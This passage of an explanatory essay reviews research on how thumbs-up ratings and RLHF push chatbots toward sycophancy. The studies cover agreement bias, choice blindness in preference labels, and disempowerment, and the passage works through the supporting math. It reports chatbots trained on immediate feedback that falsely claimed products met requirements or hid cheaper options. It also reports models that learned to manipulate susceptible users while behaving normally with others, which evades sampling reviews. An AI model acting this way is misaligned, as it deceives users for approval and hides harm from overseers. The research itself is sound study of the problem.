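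The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the source more and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Their belief that they were in the right rose by 25 to 62%, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair matters fell by 10 to 28%. The smallest of these changes came from the live conversations about real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted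 fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

These results show that a quality rating can rise while the advice becomes worse by the standard of outside observers. They are most convincing for the imagined conflicts, where there was an independent verdict. In the live chats, the model had only the participant's account, so some of its disapproval may have been undeserved and some of the low ratings justified. The experiments also compared agreement only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had found that people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments measured intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked whether participants actually apologised.

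*Does AI encourage lax thinking* (Hall and Hart, 2026), a paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, compared three chatbots. Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees". Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its ordinary settings.

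People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one. In the summary, Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and notes that the study covered one conversation on one topic and did not measure whether anyone later made a better decision.

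"I enjoyed this" and "I learned from this" are both favourable judgements, and people can make both at the same time about the same conversation, but the chatbots ranked in opposite orders on the two. A developer who asks users whether they enjoyed the conversation will keep the validating version, and one who asks whether they learned from it will keep the challenging version, although both can say that they are maximising satisfaction.

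A good adviser need not always challenge people. Lee points out that someone who needs comfort after a hard day may find contradiction accurate but cruel. At other times, people need a friend to tell them that they did something wrong and should apologise, says Anat Perry, a psychologist interviewed by the Harvard Gazette. She says they dislike hearing it at the time, but it is how they grow. A rating given immediately would count against the friend.

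### Tone in place of content

People respond to how an answer sounds and who seems to have written it, as well as to whether it agrees with them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The replies were identical, and an AI had written all of them. Participants rated the quality of the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher, while agreement raised quality ratings by 0.90 points in the same experiment. The label did not change how far the replies shifted people's judgement of the conflict, so participants could give a reply a lower rating and still be influenced by it just as much.

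Cheng and colleagues also varied whether replies sounded warm or machine-like, and found no significant overall difference in quality ratings. But *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot earned more trust, even when its information was badly wrong. Sundar attributes this to conversational answers seeming tailored to the person's question. A warm phrase in a fixed reply doesn't create that impression, which may be why the two results differ.

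Obvious flattery can also backfire. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either changed its opinions to match the user's or held to one position, and either complimented the user or stayed neutral. Participants became suspicious of the chatbot that both shifted its views and complimented them. When it shifted its views without compliments, they often missed the shifts and found it more authentic. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that participants in three other experiments considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. So ratings may discourage obvious flattery but still allow quiet agreement, which is harder for users and reviewers to notice.

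### Who rates, and what the numbers mean

Most users never rate anything. Even the hearts in Meta's chatbot appeared on only about one message in a thousand. If a share p of users is satisfied, satisfied users rate with probability a, and dissatisfied users with probability b, then the share of ratings that are positive is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users give a positive rating while 1% of dissatisfied users give a negative one. Then 75% of ratings are positive. If an update makes dissatisfied users more likely to leave without rating, and the share who give a negative rating falls to 0.5%, approval rises to 86% although nobody is any happier.

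Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, says that people who use Claude's thumbs buttons may not represent users in general. It expects the sample to contain too many conversations that stood out as good or bad. The sample can also change as models improve. When a chatbot makes fewer simple mistakes, people file fewer complaints about them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common than before. A developer can reduce these problems by asking a random sample of users for a rating, as long as most of them answer.

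Averaging ratings treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose every student gives one study plan a 4, while half give another plan a 3 and half give it a 5. Both plans average 4, but the first is better if dropping from 4 to 3 means real disappointment and moving from 4 to 5 means only slightly more pleasure.

Statisticians can avoid the assumption by using only the order of the ratings. A cumulative link model supposes that each person has an underlying opinion η and gives a rating of k or lower with probability

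P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − θₖ))

where the cut-points θₖ must rise with k but need not be evenly spaced. The data determine where they fall. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis with models of this kind and reached substantively the same conclusions, so uneven steps do not explain people's preference for agreement. The method assumes that people share the same cut-points unless the analyst adds a term for each person, which requires several ratings from everyone.

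### Choice blindness

Asking people to compare two answers avoids some of the problems with rating scales, but it still assumes that the choice expresses a preference the person has and could recognise. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a method psychologists developed for choices between photographs of faces. In the original experiments, researchers secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected, and they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

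Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset used to train reward models. Participants read each question, saw both answers side by side and picked the better one. For half of the pairs, the next page showed only the chosen answer and asked them to justify their choice. On four trials per person, that page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had chosen it.

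Participants failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%. Eleven people pointed out the other 18 swaps, and the remaining 39 people pointed out none. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

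Some participants who didn't object to a swap had probably noticed it. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen, so someone who noticed and said nothing counted as blind. Two language models coded the responses and agreed perfectly, but they could only assess what people wrote. Some justifications fitted the participant's original choice, and 40% of participants showed some form of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation afterwards.

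Wu's experiment shows that people often don't hold on to a choice between two unfamiliar texts firmly enough to defend it, and that a fluent written justification is poor evidence that they had reasons. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are worthless, because Wu swapped the answers after recording the choice, and nobody does that in ordinary data collection. A more direct reason to doubt the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing choices only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the original dataset, researchers and annotators agreed only 63% of the time.

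Unreliable labels can weaken a reward model without much lowering its accuracy, the usual check. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by ln(80/20), or 1.39 points. If random errors then reverse a fifth of the labels, A still wins 68% of comparisons, but its lead falls to 0.75 points. Wu found this pattern in reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Errors concentrated on the closest pairs did far more harm than errors on easy ones, and people are least likely to have a firm preference between close answers.

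Language models that judge in place of people have their own weakness. Wu told 15 of them that they had picked the answer they had rejected, and nine corrected the mistake almost every time. But when Wu correctly told models which answer they had picked and then urged them to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice in 91% of cases.

### Approval before and after acting

A student who approves a study plan on the evening she receives it has no results to judge it by. Ideally, a researcher would follow the same users for weeks to see how their ratings differ once they have acted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined only single conversations, but some of them contained signs of what had happened next.

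In the study, led by Anthropic, disempowerment means that a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely show whether this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. For example, a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming their theory that they are being followed, or distort their actions by writing every message in a break-up. Claude Opus 4.5 classified about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and the team checked its classifications against human labels. Severe potential was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

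To study approval, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average in conversations with signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told it the message "wasn't me".

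Part of the reversal follows from how the researchers found the cases, so the ratings don't establish that people approve of bad advice until they see the consequences. The researchers recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret tend to press thumbs-down. Users who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be counted among these cases. The figures also compare different conversations, with no record of how the same users would have rated more cautious answers. The ratings do show fairly well that users were not put off by conversations with this potential, since otherwise they would have rated them lower.

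False beliefs were an exception to the reversal. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still rated their conversations above average. A person can only rate advice lower for misleading her if she finds out that it did. Asking for a rating later therefore helps when the result is an exam mark or a quarrel, but it may not help when the advice has changed how she interprets what happens.

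Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would correct for this. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt a model into disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that the reward model scored highest. This did not reduce the rate of disempowering answers, or increase it much. The prompts were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but developers evidently cannot rely on such a reward model to screen these answers out.

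### The case for asking the user

Developers still have no obvious alternative to the user's own judgement. The student knows how much she minds a dull evening and how much the exam matters to her. A developer who overrides her rating replaces it with somebody else's idea of a good life. Sharma and colleagues accept this even though their findings count against thumbs-up ratings. They argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering them, even if it is well intended. They also allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer to the chatbot. Someone who wants help with a difficult message and is happy to send the chatbot's draft unchanged hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

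Collecting satisfaction ratings with a button also costs almost nothing, and it produces data within seconds on every subject people ask about. A survey after the exam costs more, arrives weeks later and misses everyone who has stopped using the product. Ratings from millions of conversations are imperfect, but a developer can still use them to detect that an update has made answers confusing or rude. A developer who waited for users' judgments in hindsight would keep that update running in the meantime.

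Immediate ratings are also reasonable evidence when the result is visible at once. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and check the total before rating the answer. In Anthropic's data, software development was the largest category, at about 40% of conversations, and its rate of disempowerment potential was close to zero, compared with about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. This shows that one kind of failure is rare in software conversations, but not that programmers' ratings are accurate. Code that runs today may also have a design that causes trouble in a year, which a rating given today cannot reflect.

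The argument from authority is strong, but it applies to only part of what a rating reflects. The student has authority over how much an evening off is worth to her, but no special authority over how many exam points rereading will add. Her rating on the evening of the advice mixes the two. Asking her again after the exam respects her authority just as much, and by then she is better informed. The argument therefore supports listening to users, but not favouring their earliest rating over a later one. It also has little force when the advice affects other people. In the conflicts studied by Cheng and colleagues, the person waiting for an apology could not rate the advice.

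### Which versions of satisfaction are coherent

Two of the four conditions for a coherent target do little to distinguish the kinds of satisfaction. Whichever kind the ratings measure, averaging numerical ratings ranks versions of a model consistently, even if individual users would contradict themselves when comparing answers in pairs. Every kind also leaves the problem of adding up different users' ratings. The four kinds differ in whether they refer to a definite quantity and whether the model can raise the score by shifting the user's standard.

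Approval at the end of an answer is well defined once the developer chooses the rating question and whom to ask. But a model can raise approval by siding with the user, and the same reply can leave her more convinced that it was right to side with her. The exception is advice she can check before rating it, such as a spreadsheet formula, because the result limits how much persuasion can affect her rating.

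Enjoyment during use is a more coherent target than its reputation suggests. It has a definite value if the developer samples it at random moments, and a model that makes a conversation more enjoyable by flattering the user has really increased their enjoyment, not just the measurement. Enjoyment is a sensible target when recommending a film, but mostly irrelevant when recommending a revision method.

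Life satisfaction is well defined too, since the questionnaire specifies what people are judging. But each person answers by comparing her life with her own idea of a good one, and months of advice can change that idea. A model could raise the score by helping her get what she wants or by persuading her to want less. Either might be good for her, but researchers can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

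A hindsight rating comes closest to meeting the conditions when someone other than the model asks for it, at a date fixed in advance, about a result the user can see. For example, the developer could ask a random sample of students, a week after the marks come out, "How much did this method help you in the exam?" A chatbot asking "Are you happy with the advice you've been getting?" doesn't meet the conditions, because it has had weeks to explain the marks away. Even with the first question, a student can't observe how much the method helped. She knows how she did after rereading but not how she would have done after self-testing, so she may give rereading a 4 even if self-testing would have raised her mark by six points. The developer can address this by recommending the methods to students at random and comparing the marks as well as the ratings.

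## What training on satisfaction does to a model

Ratings that favour pleasant or agreeable advice do limited harm while a company only reads them. If it trains a model on them, the model gives more of whatever earned high ratings, including false reassurance. The ratings can then become less informative, because the people giving them have just talked to a chatbot trained to raise them.

### A shop assistant trained on two kinds of rating

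Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise online shoppers and people choosing a restaurant or an online course. Their paper, *RLHS*, is named after the method they propose, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In the shop, every conversation was about three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask. She had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the cheapest option that met it. Some listings left a feature unspecified, so an honest chatbot occasionally had to say it didn't know.

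Because the researchers had written the listings and the requirements, they could calculate how good each purchase was. In their measure of true utility, a customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that fails her requirement scores −1. If the purchase meets the requirement, her score is

lowest price of any option that meets the requirement / price she paid

For example, if two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, she scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the other.

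A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the chatbot that had served it better. The researchers trained on 10,000 such choices for each of the three settings. In one version, the simulated customer chose between the chatbots as soon as the conversations ended. In the other, it first decided what to buy and learned whether the item met the requirement.

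Reinforcement learning on immediate feedback raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered their true utility. The trained Llama-2-7B chatbot had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average true utility of −0.71, so customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

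The chatbots trained on immediate feedback often claimed that a product met the requirement when it didn't, or when there was no way to tell. In one conversation, the customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot recommended a $1,010 set and said it had 8K, although the listing didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that had 8K.

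Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people in the United States. Ten people tried each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement for the item, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

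| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these chatbots on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 people per chatbot, and the chatbot with the higher rating left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

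The study also found that higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, but it found no significant correlation among those who used the other one. Training on the ratings may break their connection to benefit, so a developer can't check that connection once and rely on the result afterwards.

Training on immediate feedback also did some damage beyond shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise answers that contain invented facts. On its question-answering part, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback from the shop and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

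### Why a later rating is harder to inflate

Suppose that the customer is considering a television whose listing doesn't state its resolution. Let q be the probability that it really has 8K, and let p be how probable she thinks this is after talking to the chatbot. If we ignore the price, the purchase is worth 1 to her if the set has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If her rating reflects the value she expects, then on average

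immediate rating = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and hindsight rating = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If q is 0.2 and the chatbot's confident claim raises p to 0.9, the immediate rating is 0.8 and the average hindsight rating is −0.6. The claim changes p but not q, so the chatbot is rewarded for it only when she rates the service before finding out how the purchase turned out. The chatbot can improve the hindsight rating only by leading her to a better purchase, or to none.

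Collecting such ratings from real customers would mean letting a half-trained chatbot talk them into real purchases. Liang and colleagues avoided this by having a language model simulate the outcome. The simulator must not see the conversation, so that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said and the chatbot gains nothing by lying. Even a weak simulator was enough to turn true utility positive. True utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 when the simulator was Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's own model, and 0.18 when it was a model ten times larger.

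This protects customers from a chatbot that is rewarded for lying, but not from a simulator that is wrong. A television's resolution can be checked in the shop's records, but to judge revision advice the simulator would have to predict how much rereading will help a particular student, which students themselves tend to get wrong. If the simulator overestimates how well rereading works, as people commonly do, training will reward even an honest chatbot for recommending it.

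The length of the hindsight matters as well. The paper proves that if a person's utility is a sum of rewards over time, each step counting γ times as much as the one before, then stopping N steps after the conversation changes the estimated difference between two models by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With weekly steps, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total discounted rewards of two models can differ by at most 20. Comparing the models after ten weeks leaves a possible error of 6.3 in that difference, which falls to 0.09 after fifty weeks. A rating given a few seconds after the purchase is enough to judge a television's resolution, but judging a study routine may take most of a school year.

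Feedback given in hindsight also reflects only what happened, not what would have happened under different advice. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 one and said it was the only one that met her requirement. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so nothing in the outcome exposed the false claim. Her true utility was 0.81 instead of 1. In most of the experiments, the simulated customers learned only about the item they had bought, so the chatbot was penalised little for hiding a better option. Giving them the details of all three options lets them see when a better one was hidden.

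The human test is strong evidence about a narrow situation. The chatbots were models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. People tested only the shopping setting, where they spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase with a requirement that the researchers had given them. Training used simulated customers instead of people. In a separate check, the simulator chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging but covers few cases. No participant lived with the advice for weeks or had to decide whether the chatbot was to blame for a disappointing result.

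### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions used real users instead of simulated ones. Han and colleagues varied only the weight on predicted Love reactions, so this reward very probably caused both the 28% rise in those reactions and the model's needless goodbyes.

The model could get more hearts by saying goodbye, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. But if a goodbye really doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would increase hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% gain must have come from something else. Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone.

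The team had guarded against a better-known shortcut, writing longer answers, which reward models often favour. They checked that predicted hearts hardly depended on length, and answers stayed about as long as before, but the chatbot evidently still learned a different shortcut.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many questions at the end of their answers. Some of the lost questions were stock phrases like "How can I help you further?", which weren't useful. But an adviser that asks fewer questions may also fail to find out when the exam is or how much the user can spend. The study doesn't report how many of the lost questions were useful.

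Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the classifier sometimes scored correct refusals too low. Filtering the data made little difference, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A good adviser also has to disappoint people when safety isn't at issue, for example by telling a student that no method will teach her a year's chemistry by Monday. A safety reward is unlikely to protect answers like that.

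Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the overall figure is weak evidence about product or study recommendations. The smaller gain, 9.7%, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as though every prompt were independent, but they had assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version. Prompts from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

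### Different answers for different users

A chatbot can also raise its average rating by treating some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models could learn to manipulate susceptible users while behaving normally with everyone else.

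Training a model to raise its average rating can teach it to encourage recklessness only in the users who reward it. Suppose that 1% of users rate reckless encouragement 5 and sensible advice 3, while everyone else rates reckless encouragement 2 and sensible advice 4. Encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 1.96 points, so training would discourage it. But if the conversation shows which users belong to the 1%, encouraging only them raises the average by 0.02. Although that gain is tiny, the model learns the behaviour from conversations with those users, where it raises the rating by two points.

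Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 61% chance of seeing none of the affected users. Average satisfaction looks good, and so do the ratings from the people being misled. A developer would have to search among the users most likely to be susceptible, or give the model matched conversations that differ only in the signs of susceptibility.

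The models in this experiment are now old, and simulated users can be easier to manipulate than people. The result is therefore better evidence of what the reward encourages than of how often current chatbots manipulate users. It still shows that a developer can't rule out manipulation by checking how the model treats a typical user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For someone asking whether to leave a job or a partner, the last two are worse than flattery.

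The update combined a new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new signal can reverse which answer training favours, even if the old signal is unchanged, because it reduces the old signal's share of the total reward. Suppose that the primary reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. If the primary reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

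OpenAI's explanation shifted slightly over three days. Its statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) accordingly described the problem as too much weight on immediate thumbs-up signals. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May described training on user feedback as one of several changes that may have contributed. OpenAI did not publish a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused.

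Press reports focused more on OpenAI's decision to launch because A/B results were good, despite testers' doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that testers had been told to look at tone and style but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* was harsher and said the company had ignored its expert testers. Both reports draw on OpenAI's own statements, so they interpret the events but don't independently confirm them.

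The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly repeated the training reward, with both using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. If people press thumbs-up for agreement, a model that agrees too much will do well in both training and the test. Such a test can reveal very little, as with Liang and colleagues' two shop assistants, whose immediate ratings were almost the same. A test needs some measure that the training didn't use, such as the model's performance on a set of conversations in which the user is clearly wrong.

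Users helped expose the fault. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. People who had used the model for a couple of days complained in their own words, and their complaints contained information that the share of thumbs-up ratings hadn't captured. The episode is evidence against a particular way of adding up users' reactions, much more than against listening to users.

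### When training amplifies agreement

OpenAI's explanation leaves open why a fairly mild preference for agreement should change a model so much. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, for example that rereading is the most effective way to revise. Some of the starting model's possible answers endorse the belief and others correct it.

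The ideal RLHF solution multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales. Let g be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The average of g is then the share of agreeing answers, and training changes it by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. If p is the initial share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers, the same change is

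p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Everything in this expression except m₁ − m₀ is positive, as long as the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when m₁ > m₀, meaning that agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards.

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers endorse rereading, each with a reward of 1, and the rest are corrections, each with a reward of 0.5. Training raises the share of answers that endorse rereading to 54% when β is 0.5 and to 98% when β is 0.1. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the strength of the training.

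When training is gentle, meaning that β is large, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers. If they do, agreement increases. Stronger training gives more weight to the best-scoring answers, which can turn a decrease in agreement into an increase. For example, suppose nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3. Their average is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for correcting answers. With β at 10, the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 30% to 29.7%, but with β at 1, it rises from 30% to 43%. A developer who tests a lightly trained model and finds less sycophancy therefore can't assume that more training will reduce it further.

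The rewards in turn come from raters' choices. Take every pair that sets an agreeing answer against a correcting one, and let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, the average reward of agreeing answers is higher exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with one correction. They prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The nine add 3.6 to the sum of log-odds and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so B is negative and gentle training reduces agreement.

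Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's false belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsements had the higher average reward. The team then sampled several answers from an ordinary chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others.

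This supports the theory, but it also shows that optimising a reward model can reduce sycophancy on most prompts of this kind. The prompts were all quiz questions with a known answer, and raters can often recognise a factual mistake. They have less evidence to judge by when a user asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

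Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this, but if they are right, thumbs and hearts are riskier training data than paid raters' judgements, since nearly every reaction in a chatbot comes from the person who asked.

They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

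λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is not greater than m₀

In the rereading example this comes to 0.5, which equals the advantage that agreeing answers had. The developer needs to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, which is difficult for advice about people's lives. The penalty also only keeps agreement at its starting level, so a model that flattered users before this stage of training will still flatter them afterwards.

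### Whether preference data are to blame

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that models are already sycophantic before preference training. They studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, small language models whose developers released versions from every stage of training. These include the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after preference training, and the final release.

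The team gave every version three tests. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Another measured how often it sides with the user's stated opinion when choosing between two positions. The third tested whether its answers to requests for advice validate users, avoid direct guidance or accept doubtful assumptions.

In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the fine-tuned version had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the version trained on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Tülu 3, for example, sycophancy on requests for advice rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7%. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage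 of reinforcement learning in which programs check the answers.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and confirmed that pushing the activations along it made answers more sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The example answers scored about as high as the preference data in two of the three models, and slightly lower in OLMo 3. The models were also trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference examples. The team concludes that developers' choice of example answers contributes more to sycophancy than people's preferences do, but acknowledges that these measurements don't prove what caused it.

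The 92% figure understates the effect of preferences on some tests. Tülu 3 went from 84.8% to 92.0% when trained on preferences. A model with no tendency to agree would side with the user's opinion half the time, and measured from that neutral score of 50%, the increase is about a fifth. The preferred answers in the data also activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones in all three families, which suggests that preferences did make models more likely to agree, even if other effects often cancelled this out.

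Preferences may also have shaped the example answers, because many came from frontier models that had already been trained on human preferences. A small model that copies such answers could indirectly pick up a tendency to agree with users. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this, because frontier developers don't release their data.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked at the preferences directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Agreeing with the user is often right, as when a student correctly says that her plan leaves no time for sleep, so they count agreement as sycophancy only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. An automated grader judged both the claim and the response, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts about 92% of the time.

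In three public datasets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, they preferred the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims.

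Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but training can amplify a weak preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, which is a lead of 0.35 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, the ideal RLHF solution would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. This is not a forecast, because real pairs differ in many other ways, but it shows why we can't tell from the size of the gap in the data alone how much a trained model will flatter people. The researchers audited the datasets without training models on them.

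Some gaps were also much larger than the average. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since Chatbot Arena is the dataset where people judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and across all claims HH-RLHF had a larger gap than Chatbot Arena, so the comparison makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

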